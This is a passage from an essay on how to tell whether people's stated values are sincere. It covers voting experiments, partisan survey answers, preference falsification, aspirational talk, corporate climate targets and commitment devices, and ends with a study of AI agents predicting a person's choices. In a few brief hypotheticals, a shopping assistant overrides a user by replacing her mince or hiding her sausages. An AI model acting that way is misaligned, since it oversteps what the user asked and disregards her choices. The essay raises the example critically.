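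Tyran and Wagner count two experiments that clearly support the theory, three that give it weak support and four that give it none. Tyran had worked on three of the nine, so he wasn't a neutral judge, though one of those three weakly supports the theory. The tally also treats a small effect in a small sample as a failure. The experiments use different methods, which could affect their results. Experimenters who enlarge the electorate to make each vote count less also change how many people gain or lose from the result. Picking one voter at random avoids this, but it may not feel like an election, because whoever is picked bears the whole responsibility.

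Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2020) found support for the theory in *Counting on My Vote Not Counting*. Members of their laboratory committees were more likely to vote for a charitable donation when the committee was larger or the proposal needed more votes to pass, both of which make a single vote less likely to decide the outcome. The model they fitted to the results also allows for people who don't think far ahead about what others will do and who may misjudge how much their own votes matter.

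### Unkind votes

Losing control over the result can also make people behave worse. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered people money to agree to have a mouse killed. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one person agreed. Significantly more people agreed in groups than alone.

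This looks like the opposite of what the expressive theory predicts because being in a group made generosity cheaper in Tyran's elections but less useful in the mouse experiment. A generous vote usually cost the voter nothing because it didn't change the result. A person who refused to kill a mouse always gave up the money, and in a group she probably saved no mice by doing so. If each of the other seven has an even chance of agreeing, all seven will refuse only once in 128 times. Her refusal therefore saves a sixteenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse if she decides alone.

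That explanation doesn't fit a Swedish experiment described in Nautilus' *Envy at the Ballot Box*. Participants could give another person 50 units of money or only 40, while getting 40 themselves either way. In a second version, they would earn one unit more by choosing the generous option. When people decided alone, 57% withheld the extra money, and when they voted in a group, 68% did. Gustav Tinghög, one of the researchers, had thought voting might make people more generous, since a vote is an easy way to look good. His team found that voters were more willing to stop someone else from gaining, but no more generous or selfish.

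Tinghög calls this envy, but withholding the money in the first version also produces an equal split, which Shayo and Harel counted as the ethical choice. A voter might feel that she was standing up for equality, or that nobody should do better than she does. Both would be expressive votes, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

### Real elections

Outside the laboratory, economists rarely know what a voter stood to gain from each result. Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager (2020) found an exception. Students at a German university voted on whether all of them should buy discounted passes for public transport and cultural events, and usage records showed what the passes were worth to each student. Students who stood to gain more were much more likely to turn out and vote yes. Altruism or the wish to express something was decisive for a significant minority, but Meya and colleagues ruled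 out purely expressive voting as an explanation of the overall vote.

Tyran and Wagner describe a French case in which people had almost nothing to gain by voting. Because of time zones, many people in French overseas territories used to vote in presidential elections after the media had published exit polls from the mainland. Knowing the likely winner cut turnout by about 11%, but many people still voted. They may have felt a duty to vote or wanted to back the winner, so their votes aren't necessarily strong evidence of their values.

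If enough people vote expressively, they can bring about a result that few of them want. Tyran and Wagner suggest that this happened in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Afterward, some people told reporters that they had voted Leave in protest and now regretted it. It's hard to tell what their regret shows, since someone who voted Leave because she expected to benefit could also regret it after seeing the consequences.

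Some people seem to vote more generously when their votes hardly matter, but fewer than the theory's simplest version suggests. If our meat-eater votes to ban battery cages, she may also just be voting with the people around her.

### Cheering for a party in a survey

A survey answer has even less effect than a vote. Someone who tells a pollster that unemployment rose under a president she dislikes doesn't change the unemployment rate, and she may enjoy saying it. American political scientists have long found that Democrats and Republicans answer such factual questions differently, and in 2015 two groups of researchers asked whether their beliefs differ too.

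John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber paid some respondents for correct answers. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and a Republican gets 10 cents' worth of satisfaction from picking the one that flatters her party. With no payment, she picks it whatever she believes. Now suppose a correct answer earns $1, and she thinks the flattering answer is 10% likely to be right and an unflattering one 50% likely. The flattering answer is then worth 20 cents to her on average, including the satisfaction, and the unflattering one is worth 50 cents, so she picks the one she thinks is most likely to be right.

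If she has no idea, each answer is worth 20 cents, so she goes back to the flattering one for the satisfaction, and her answer doesn't show that she doesn't know. If she is also offered 33 cents to say "don't know", she will say it, because the flattering guess is worth only 30 cents to her, including the satisfaction.

Bullock and colleagues found that paying for correct answers cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. In their second experiment, the reduction was about 60%, and it rose to about 80% when they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know". The additional drop suggests that many partisans gave a loyal answer because they had no real belief on the subject, not because they were hiding what they knew.

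Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna ran similar tests with questions about the economy. Paying people for correct answers narrowed the partisan gap, and so did a message asking them to answer accurately. The message offered no money for giving up a party-loyal answer, so some respondents had probably treated a question about the unemployment rate as a chance to say what they thought of the president.

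Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) found a way to detect party-loyal answers without paying anyone. In January 2017, just after Donald Trump's inauguration and a public argument about the size of the crowd, they surveyed 1,388 Americans. They showed some of them two unlabeled photographs, one of Trump's crowd and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration, and asked which had more people. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the emptier photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted.

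Since respondents were looking at the photographs, it is hard to believe that many of those Trump voters were sincerely mistaken. They probably recognized the pictures and wanted to support their side. A few percent may have clicked carelessly, as in the other groups, which leaves about one Trump voter in eight who probably gave the wrong answer out of loyalty. 85% of Trump voters gave the correct answer, even though it was awkward for their side.

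Schaffner and Luks asked the remaining respondents which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong, against 8% of Clinton voters. Those wrong answers could easily be sincere, because anyone who believed Trump had drawn the bigger crowd would naturally match him with the fuller photograph.

### Partisans who mean it

Adam Berinsky (2018) looked for party-loyal answers to more serious questions. He studied Republicans who said that Obama was a Muslim and Democrats who said that people in the federal government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. In several experiments, he tried to separate people who believed these rumors from people who were only expressing dislike. He found no sign that the answers about Obama were expressive, and very little sign that the answers about the attacks were.

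Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) paid for correct answers, as Bullock's group had, but also let respondents look for information before answering. The payments narrowed the gap between the parties' answers only modestly and had no effect on where people looked. Democrats and Republicans still chose sources that favored their own side, and their web-browsing records showed the same habits outside the survey. Peterson and Iyengar concluded that most of the disagreement was sincere, because partisans look for congenial information and believe what they find.

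These results are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Few people have a firm belief about how much inflation rose in a particular year, so party loyalty can shape their answers, and a small payment can remove that effect. A rumor about the president's religion is easier to remember, and someone who repeats it has often heard it from people she trusts.

Payments can also close the gap between the parties when people were sincere. A respondent who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures may give the official number to collect her dollar, which makes it look as though she had only been cheering for her party. A payment may also make her think harder and abandon a belief she really did hold a minute earlier. And a gap can remain after a payment of 50 cents even if people are insincere, because they may get more than 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from the loyal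 answer.

### No answer key for values

Paying respondents for accuracy works, to the extent that it does, because researchers can look up facts such as the unemployment rate. They know which answer to reward, and respondents know this. If a survey asks "How much do you care about animals?", only the respondent could know the answer, and even they may not. Paying people to say "a lot" would get more of them to say it, whether or not it was true.

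A researcher could instead make the answer binding by saying, "If you tell me you care a lot, I'll send $20 of your payment to an animal shelter." This would discourage careless answers, but it would measure whether the respondent would rather have $20 than help the shelter, which is different from how much she thinks animals matter. A person can sincerely think animals matter a great deal and still be short of money this month.

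In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a cleverer payment scheme, which he called a Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives her own answer and guesses how many others will give each answer, and she is paid more if her answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who holds a view tends to think it more widespread than other people do, which is close to the false consensus effect. She therefore expects others to underestimate it, so her honest answer is the one she should expect to be more common than predicted.

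This removes the need for an answer key, but only under fairly strong assumptions about how people reason, and the payment still has to outweigh the pleasure of a flattering answer. At best, it gets people to report what they believe about themselves. A meat-eater who has wrongly convinced herself that she cares deeply about animals will be paid for saying so, even though a similar mistake about whether inflation fell would lose her money. Researchers can therefore reduce people's reasons to lie about their values, but they can't check whether the answers are true.

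Researchers can make it safer for people to tell the truth. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, without saying which. One group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. Nobody can identify any individual's answer. This helps most when people hide their views because they fear what others will think, rather than because they enjoy showing loyalty.

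### Saying what is safe

People sometimes respond to social pressure by publicly stating preferences they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes a person weighing three things when she chooses what to say in public: how much her words will affect the outcome, how others will treat her for them, and how unpleasant it is to hide what she thinks. In a large group her words barely affect the outcome, so she mostly weighs other people's reactions against her discomfort at hiding her view.

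Other people's reactions depend on how many of them have already spoken up, and this can make public opinion unstable. Imagine ten members of a farming cooperative who all defend battery cages in public. Nine would criticize the cages if enough others had done so first, and the tenth never would. The first two each need one other critic, the third needs two, the fourth needs three, and so on, up to eight for the ninth. All ten keep defending the cages because none of them is willing to be the first critic.

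Then the first member sells her farm. She has nothing left to fear, so she says what she thinks. The second member needed one other critic before he would speak, so now he speaks too. Two critics are enough for the third member, and so on until nine of the ten have criticized the cages.

Now change one detail, so that the third member needs three others instead of two.

| | Others who must speak first, for members 1 to 10 | Members who end up speaking |
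|---|---|---|
| First cooperative | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 9 |
| Second cooperative | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 2 |

In the second cooperative, only the first two members speak. The two cooperatives may have identical private opinions, with one member of the second slightly more nervous, yet a visitor would think that almost everyone in the first opposes cages and almost everyone in the second accepts them.

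Kuran used this model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. Citizens who privately disliked their governments had seen neighbors who appeared to support those governments. Once a few people protested without serious punishment, others joined, and regimes that had looked secure for decades fell within weeks.

A chain reaction like this may not end with everyone being honest. The ninth member of the first cooperative may not mind cages, and may have criticized them only because eight colleagues had. If so, he was telling the truth before and is misstating his view now. Someone who arrives afterwards can't distinguish him from the woman who started it. This is also a reason to worry about an AI that learns its morality from public statements, since it could mistake what was safe to say for what people valued.

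The model's weakness is that nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand, so one can explain either a revolution or a quiet decade afterward by supposing whatever thresholds fit. The model's components are easier to test. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and found that a large majority privately thought women should be free to work outside the home. Most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from about 23% to about 32%.

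Those men had been holding back partly because they misjudged one another's views. Some may have given the researchers the answer they thought educated foreigners wanted, but that wouldn't explain why learning their neighbors' views changed what they did. If the meat-eater lives in a cattle town and says nothing about animals, her silence is also weak evidence that she doesn't care.

### Values that support allies

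Kuran assumes that people have private preferences and hide them. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2023), David Pinsof, David Sears and Martie Haselton propose a more radical view, the alliance theory of political belief systems. They think people first pick their allies and then say whatever helps those allies. Most accounts of ideology instead derive political positions from values, such as equality or respect for authority.

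On their account, people choose allies who resemble them, who are useful to them, or who share their friends and enemies. They then defend those allies in predictable ways, playing down the harm their allies do and playing up the harm others do to them. They put their allies' successes down to merit and their failures to bad luck, and do the opposite for rivals. They bring in moral principles last, as arguments for their side. A partisan might appeal to public order when the police break up her rivals' protest and to freedom when they break up her allies', while her rivals do the reverse.

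This differs from moral grandstanding, in which a speaker wants personal admiration. The person Pinsof and colleagues describe is working for her side and may not expect credit for herself. She may also be completely sincere, because someone who believes her own arguments makes a better advocate.

The theory would explain why the same opinions don't go together everywhere. Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto (2019) compared surveys from dozens of countries and found that people with traditional cultural views often favored more government intervention in the economy, whereas American conservatives favor less. We'd expect the same combination of opinions in most countries if both came from one underlying value, but different combinations if they depend on which groups have formed a coalition.

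Geoffrey Cohen's experiments, published in 2003, suggest that party loyalty can override principle. He gave American students either a generous or a harsh welfare policy to judge. When they didn't know who supported it, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told them which party supported it, they mostly followed their party, even if that meant liberals backing the harsh policy. The students denied that the party had influenced them much and said they had judged the policy on its content.

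However, a voter can follow her party for reasons other than helping allies. If she thinks her party shares her values and has studied the details, its endorsement is evidence that the policy is better than it looks, just as she might take a medicine she knows nothing about because her doctor recommends it. Cohen's students might have cared about the poor even if they were wrong about what influenced them.

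A second difficulty is that the theory needs a way to identify allies without looking at people's opinions. If our only evidence that two groups are allies is that their members defend each other, we can't use the alliance to explain why they do. Similarity is a particularly awkward criterion because it can include shared values. A vegetarian might side with environmentalists because both think humans should do less damage to other species, and that alliance would be real, but it would come from a value they already shared.

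Concern for animals is hard for the theory to explain. A hen can't vote, return a favor or join a coalition, so taking her side brings no useful ally. Pinsof and colleagues could answer that animal advocates are really siding with other advocates, or against farmers they already disliked. That may be true of some advocates, but it doesn't fit a farmer's daughter who stops eating meat and spends every family dinner arguing with people she loves.

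A better way to tell whether someone is expressing a value or loyalty to her side is to see whether she applies the value when it hurts that side. If the meat-eater condemns cruelty on farms owned by her political opponents but excuses the same cruelty by her friends, she is probably using the principle to help her friends. Condemning both is some evidence that she holds the value, though she might be showing off her fairness. A person who fails the test might still hold the value sincerely but be unable to believe that her friends are cruel.

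## Statements about the person one wants to become

People often state a value without claiming to hold it already. A woman who ate ham at lunch may tell a friend "I'm trying to be someone who cares about animals". Her statement is aspirational, because it describes the person she wants to become, so eating ham doesn't prove her wrong. Checking a stated value against someone's behavior assumes that she claims to hold the value already.

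Like the shopper's own list, her sentence sets an aim, so it is false only if she had no such aim when she said it. Listeners can easily miss this when the speaker states the aim in the present tense. A man on his second day without cigarettes may turn one down by saying "I don't smoke", meaning it as a rule he is setting for himself. Anyone who takes that as a report of his habits will feel deceived if they see him smoke that weekend.

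### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such aims in his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is for something in the world, such as a steak. A second-order desire, also called a meta-preference, is about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the steak.

Frankfurt describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", an addict who has the same cravings but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The two men may take the same dose at the same time every day, so watching them wouldn't reveal the difference.

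In 1977, Amartya Sen put a similar idea in economists' terms by letting people rank whole sets of preferences. Suppose ranking R1 puts meat above lentils and ranking R2 puts lentils above meat. If the meat-eater would rather have R2 than R1, then "I wish I preferred lentils" is true, even though all her dinners fit R1.

Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a desire to determine what one does. The meat-eater might want to feel more for animals because she admires tender-hearted people, without wanting the feeling to determine what she eats. If her shopping assistant replaced the mince because she said "I wish I cared more", it would be acting on a volition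 she may not have.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire. When a wish to quit conflicts with a craving, it isn't obvious why the wish should represent the person just because it is about the craving. Adding a third-order desire raises the same question again.

A wish to be different may also come from someone else. The psychologist Edward Tory Higgins proposed in 1987 that people compare themselves with an ideal self, which has the traits they hope to have, and an ought self, which has the traits they feel obliged to have, often because parents, partners or a church demand them. He predicted that falling short of the ideal self makes people sad and disappointed, while falling short of the ought self makes them anxious and guilty.

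If that were reliable, a listener could learn whose standard the meat-eater is using by noticing how she feels after a burger. But people who fall short of one standard usually fall short of the other too, which makes the two hard to separate. Higgins predicted that each kind of gap would go with its own emotion, but June Tangney and colleagues found in 1998 that every kind went with a tendency to feel shame. The distinction is still useful, because "I want to be a vegetarian" may mean that she wants it herself or that she feels pressure from her daughter.

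### Valuing what one can't fully see yet

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who, unlike Frankfurt's addict, don't quite know what they want. For example, someone who signs up for a music course because she hopes to love classical music won't quite know what she is hoping for until she loves it.

Standard decision theory makes the student look irrational, because it takes her present preferences as given and she would currently enjoy another course more. Other philosophers have treated such changes as a leap, in which a person decides to be transformed and the transformation then happens to her. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that Callard rejects this picture because she thinks the change is itself something the person does. Thomason's review, also titled *Aspiration*, describes becoming a parent as a long process rather than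 a leap. People imagine having children, read about it and spend time with other people's children, and they decide partway through.

Callard says that aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which have two sides. For a student learning to appreciate music, the near side is something she can already value, such as her teacher's enthusiasm or a good grade. The far side is the value of the music, which only her future self will fully understand. She knows the near side isn't the whole reason, so a good grade won't satisfy her if she still finds the music dull.

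Callard also uses this idea to answer a puzzle about creating oneself. If a new value follows from a person's old values, it isn't really new. If it doesn't, it seems to have arrived by accident, so the person can't take credit for it. Callard replies that the student already partly grasps the value and works to grasp it fully.

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, the pursuit of something whose value a person already understands, such as money or status. The meat-eater is ambitious if she gives up meat to win her friends' admiration, but aspiring if she suspects that her vegetarian friends see something in animals that she misses, and she wants to see it too.

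*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants have no actual desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. The criticism seems right for most real cases, since people usually take up music because some of it already moves them. But it doesn't affect the most important point for a listener, that a sincere aspirant may be unable to say exactly what she is aiming at. Her vagueness about what "caring about animals" involves is not evidence of insincerity.

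### Companies that talk ahead of what they do

Companies make aspirational statements too, and they leave years of records to compare with those statements. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a gap between words and action isn't necessarily bad, because the words can stimulate improvement. Their later paper, *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), describes aspirational talk as statements about an organization that its practices can't yet live up to.

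Talking about a goal could lead a company to act on it. Managers may need to talk about a goal for some time before they understand what it requires. Employees and critics may hold the company to what it said. Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* describes interviews by Lisa Koep with CSR professionals, one of whom called public statements a "commitment device".

Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, gives a less hopeful account. An organization that depends on groups with conflicting demands can't satisfy them all through action, but it can satisfy one group with talk, another with formal decisions and a third with action. Brunsson calls this hypocrisy and thinks such organizations have good reason to practice it.

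His main example is a Swedish town that could afford only one large building project. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked a school first among 44 projects and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last, and a month later they left it out of the budget. The following year, the town carried out only one of the projects, a new Town Hall.

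These contradictions can arise without anyone lying. Different people can sincerely speak for different groups, and the contradiction appears only when someone puts all their statements together. Similarly, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) concluded from 169 interviews with company executives that a gap between policy and practice can arise without managers intending it, while an organization is trying to learn how to meet complicated and shifting demands.

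Brunsson later claimed that talk in one direction compensates for action in the opposite direction. For instance, setting up a council for gender equality may reassure everyone that somebody is dealing with the problem, which lets the organization postpone acting on it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, accept that this happens but think Brunsson looks at too short a period, because words that excuse inaction this year may embarrass the organization in five years.

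Both sides can cite the oil company BP. Its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign in the early 2000s let it sound committed to sustainability while it went on selling fossil fuels, as Brunsson would expect. The slogan also inspired parodies and, according to Christensen and colleagues, increased the pressure on BP to phase those fuels out. In 2020 BP set a target of cutting its oil and gas output by 40% within ten years, but it weakened that target in 2023 and had abandoned it by 2025.

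Banks' experience with the Equator Principles is just as mixed. These are voluntary standards, launched in 2003, that banks use to judge the social and environmental risks of large projects before financing them. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) uses them to study how companies can come to take seriously a standard they have formally adopted. A bank that signs for show may later find it awkward not to comply. But the campaign group BankTrack, quoted by Law Gazette, says that Equator banks still finance projects that violate indigenous people's rights and worsen climate change.

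High aspirations can also turn a company's own staff against it. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* studied a cosmetics company with awards for sustainability and found that its ambitious language raised employees' moral expectations. Their opinion of the company then fell further when its practice didn't match.

Larger samples allow a rough test. If talk leads to action, companies that talk more should later do more. If talk replaces action, they should do less than similar companies that keep quiet. If talk is empty, it shouldn't predict what companies do. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) points out that a simple cheap-talk model implies roughly this last result for costless green claims.

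*Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022, since updated) examined what managers at 4,921 companies said about climate on calls with investors between 2002 and 2024. When managers talked about climate more than their company's size, industry and similar features would explain, the company tended to cut its carbon dioxide emissions later. The link was strongest for unscripted answers to questions, which fits the idea that prepared remarks are easier to use for show. In industries such as energy, where cutting emissions is hard, the cuts appeared only over longer periods.

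Share prices tended to fall after managers brought up the climate. Managers therefore seem to give something up by raising the subject, which makes their words more credible. But the study doesn't show that the words caused the emissions cuts, because managers who already plan to reduce emissions have more reason to mention them.

Two other studies found less evidence that companies act on what they say. Kim, Jiang and Greiner (2025), in *Executive presentations and environmental action in polluting industries*, analyzed 1,456 presentations and found only a marginal association between environmental talk and later environmental action. The association depended on how much speakers used concrete numbers, but not on how concrete their stories were. Coen, Herman and Pegram (2022), in *An empirical analysis of the climate 'talk–walk' hypothesis*, compared 725 sustainability reports with ten years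 of emissions. Some commitments looked genuine, but many looked like little more than greenwashing.

Talk goes with somewhat more action on average, or with little change, and these studies don't report the general reversal that Brunsson's stronger claim implies. But the incentives he described do exist. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Eighty-eight (9%) missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared. Finnair's was one of these, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). When 2020 came, the airline's financial statements omitted the old target and gave two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

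News media covered only three of the 88 failures. Companies had earned better press and better environmental scores by announcing their targets, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty for missing them. The 61% of companies whose targets neither failed nor vanished have a better record, but some had probably chosen easy targets, and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020 anyway. Targets are now so common that having one does little to distinguish a company. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and considers many of those targets at risk.

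### Hypocrisy that calls for reform

Punishing every gap between words and conduct could do harm if some of those gaps lead to improvement. Critch (2024) makes this argument in *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* about companies that build advanced AI while warning that it could wipe out humanity. He compares several things such a company might do after saying that nobody should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without regulation.

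The company could refuse to build AGI. It could build AGI openly and use its money and position to push for regulation, which Critch calls reformative hypocrisy. It could build AGI and declare regulation hopeless, which he calls erosive because it weakens the norm the company claims to support. Or it could be dishonest, either by building AGI in secret or by publicly calling for regulation while quietly undermining it.

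Critch thinks reformative hypocrisy can do more good than abstaining, because it uses resources taken from the dangerous activity to restrain that activity. He wants critics to reward it and blame only the other kinds of hypocrisy. They would have to change a habit to do this, since people often condemn hypocrisy whether or not it does harm, as *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025) notes.

A commenter on Critch's post objected that none of this is hypocrisy, since someone who wants higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for not donating extra money to the government. That is right about people who want a rule for everyone. The meat-eater can say the law should ban battery cages and still buy cheap eggs in the meantime without contradicting herself, but not if she says that buying those eggs is wrong.

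The reformative kind is also hard to identify in practice. Critch admits that a company secretly working against regulation can pass for a reformer for a long time. Commenters disagreed even about someone as public as Elon Musk, who had lobbied for AI regulation before starting another AI company. One thought critics had been unfair to him but still thought he was causing vast harm. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* argues that leniency toward AI companies' public statements is a mistake when the stakes are so high and the companies' incentives are so bad.

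Critch's argument also depends on how much harm the hypocrite prevents compared with how much they cause. A company that earns billions from a dangerous technology and spends a few million asking for rules may add far more danger than it removes, however honest it is. Critch says the hypocrisy must be "sufficiently actively reformative" but gives no way to measure that.

### Telling aspiration from display

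A person may reveal whether an aspiration is her own by what she does when nobody hears about it. Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues tested something close to this in 2009. In one experiment, law students stated an intention to make good use of opportunities to study, then could work on practice cases for as long as they liked. Students worked for less time if the experimenter had read and acknowledged their intention than if nobody had noticed it. The researchers think recognition gave students a premature sense of being lawyers.

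Those samples were small, and an audience can also help people reach their goals. In 2016 Benjamin Harkin and colleagues combined 138 experiments that prompted people to monitor their progress toward goals, and found that monitoring worked better when people reported their results or made them public. So a woman who really wants to give up meat has a good reason to tell everyone. Private statements can also be signals, since someone who writes about her compassion only in a diary may be signaling to herself.

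Another sign is accepting a penalty for failure. In a 2010 paper, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested this with about 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. They offered some of them a savings account in which they would deposit money for six months and then take a urine test. The bank returned the money if the test found no nicotine and gave it to charity otherwise.

Eleven percent of the smokers offered the account signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer affected only people who signed up, about 3 in every 11 of them quit because of it. The other 8 either failed or would have quit anyway.

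But refusing such a contract is weak evidence that an aspiration is insincere. A smoker may distrust the bank, need the money or doubt that she can succeed. In an American trial that Scott Halpern and colleagues published in 2015, 90% of smokers offered a program that paid them for quitting accepted it, compared with 14% of those offered one that required a $150 deposit of their own money. Among everyone offered each program, 16% of the first group and 10% of the second stayed off cigarettes for six months. Anyone who used the deposit as a test of sincerity would have dismissed many people who were able to quit.

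Accepting a contract can also mislead. Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts that penalized them for going too rarely, and others that penalized them for going too often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second, which suggests that many were confused or just being agreeable. In Anett John's savings experiment in the Philippines, 55% of clients broke plans they had designed themselves and paid the penalty. They may have been sincere but wrong about what they could do.

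A listener can also learn from how someone responds to failure. Someone with an aspiration should regret failing even in private and try again, while someone who was only putting on a display has no reason to. John Norcross and Dominic Vangarelli followed 200 people who had made New Year's resolutions. After two years only 19% were still succeeding, and more than half of these had slipped at least once, with an average of 14 slips. In a later study, Norcross and colleagues compared people who made resolutions with people who wanted to change the same things but made none. Six months later, 46% of those who made resolutions reported success, compared with 4% of those who didn't. The resolvers may have been more determined to start with, and nobody checked the reports.

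Michael Chaiton and colleagues estimated in 2016, from a study of smokers in Ontario, that quitting smoking may take even more attempts, perhaps 30 or more. An observer who gives up on a smoker after her fifth attempt usually does so too early.

Janet Polivy and Peter Herman argue that people keep making the same unrealistic resolutions partly because making one brings hope and a feeling of control. Someone's tenth identical diet may therefore show that she enjoys starting diets. Changing her method, for example by no longer keeping ice cream in the house, is better evidence that she wants to lose weight.

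A lack of regret can be equally misleading. Michael Wohl and colleagues found that students who forgave themselves for putting off studying for one exam put it off less before the next. If the meat-eater eats a burger without regret and cooks lentils the next day, she is doing better than someone who regrets the burger and orders another.

According to Callard, aspirants should also welcome help because they know that their grasp of the value is incomplete. She calls them "characteristically needy people" in a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described a good example in 2004. A financial adviser had urged workers at one company to save more, but many wouldn't do so right away. He offered these workers a plan that would increase their savings with each pay raise, and 78% joined. Over 40 months, their average savings rate rose from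 3.5% to 13.6% of pay.

Anyone who judged those workers by their first refusal would have concluded that they didn't want to save. But inertia may explain part of their later success. They had to act to leave the plan but not to stay in it, so staying is weaker evidence than joining that they wanted to save.

Many people who want to change turn down help. In a 2015 American survey, 68% of smokers said they wanted to quit and 55% had tried in the past year, but fewer than a third of those who tried had used counseling or medication. Some people can't afford help, and others want to succeed by themselves. The meat-eater might be delighted by a cookbook from a friend but annoyed by an assistant that hides sausages from her. We could infer very little about her view of animals from that annoyance, because it would mostly reflect her view of the assistant.

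### Deciding which self is real

Someone weighing these signs may already have a view about which side of the person should prevail. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested how such views affect judgment in "Value Judgments and the True Self" (2014). They described people who had changed or were in conflict with themselves, and asked participants which behavior came from the person's true self. Participants were more likely to pick the behavior they considered morally good.

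In one case, a man was attracted to other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that his attraction came from his true self. When the researchers instead gave the man a tolerant belief and an intolerant feeling, liberals favored the belief, so the difference wasn't due to liberals trusting feelings more than beliefs. Participants all read the same few sentences about him, so their disagreement came from their own values.

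The habit seems to be widespread. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2018 that even Americans with a low opinion of humanity tended to think people's true selves were good. They found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

An experiment that Knobe and Erica Roedder published in 2009 bears even more directly on how to read value statements. Some participants read about George, who believes he should promote the interests of his own race at the expense of others. He sometimes feels guilty about harming people of other races and acts on that guilt, but he wishes he could get rid of it. Others read about a George who believes in racial equality and wishes he could get rid of his racist impulses. Participants were more willing to say that the first George valued equality than that the second valued advantage for his own race.

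The two cases are alike by Frankfurt's standard, because each George rejects one of his impulses and has a clear idea of the person he wants to be. But participants respected the second George's aspiration and partly overruled the first's. Callard's theory has a similar asymmetry. She holds that nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because aspiring means coming to grasp something that really is valuable.

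Most people share many moral values, so observers who assume that a stranger sides with her kinder impulse will often be right. The assumption becomes risky when people disagree about what is kind or right, because observers then fill in their own answer and believe it is hers.

Suppose a farmer's son says, "I want to stop feeling sick when we slaughter the pigs." He practices when nobody is around, asks his father for help, and is disappointed in himself each time he has to leave the barn. He shows most of the signs that would convince an animal lover that the meat-eater's aspiration was sincere. A vegetarian may still feel sure that the nausea reflects who he really is, and an AI trained on vegetarians' views of what people are really like may draw the same conclusion.

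## Machines given people's words, choices or ideals

An assistant could learn about the farmer's son from what he says about slaughtering pigs, what he does in the barn, or how he describes the man he wants to be. Researchers have built systems that use each kind of evidence and compared how well they perform, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers defined good performance.

### Written instructions and past choices

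Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between lotteries, such as a sure sum and an 80% chance of a larger one. After 13 choices, participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while they wrote, and they had reason to take care because their bonus might depend on the agent's choices.

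One agent then received only a participant's choices, and another received only her instructions. Both ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The participant made 13 new choices, and Ellis and Huang counted how many each agent predicted. They also tried giving agents other information.

| What the agent received | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
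| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

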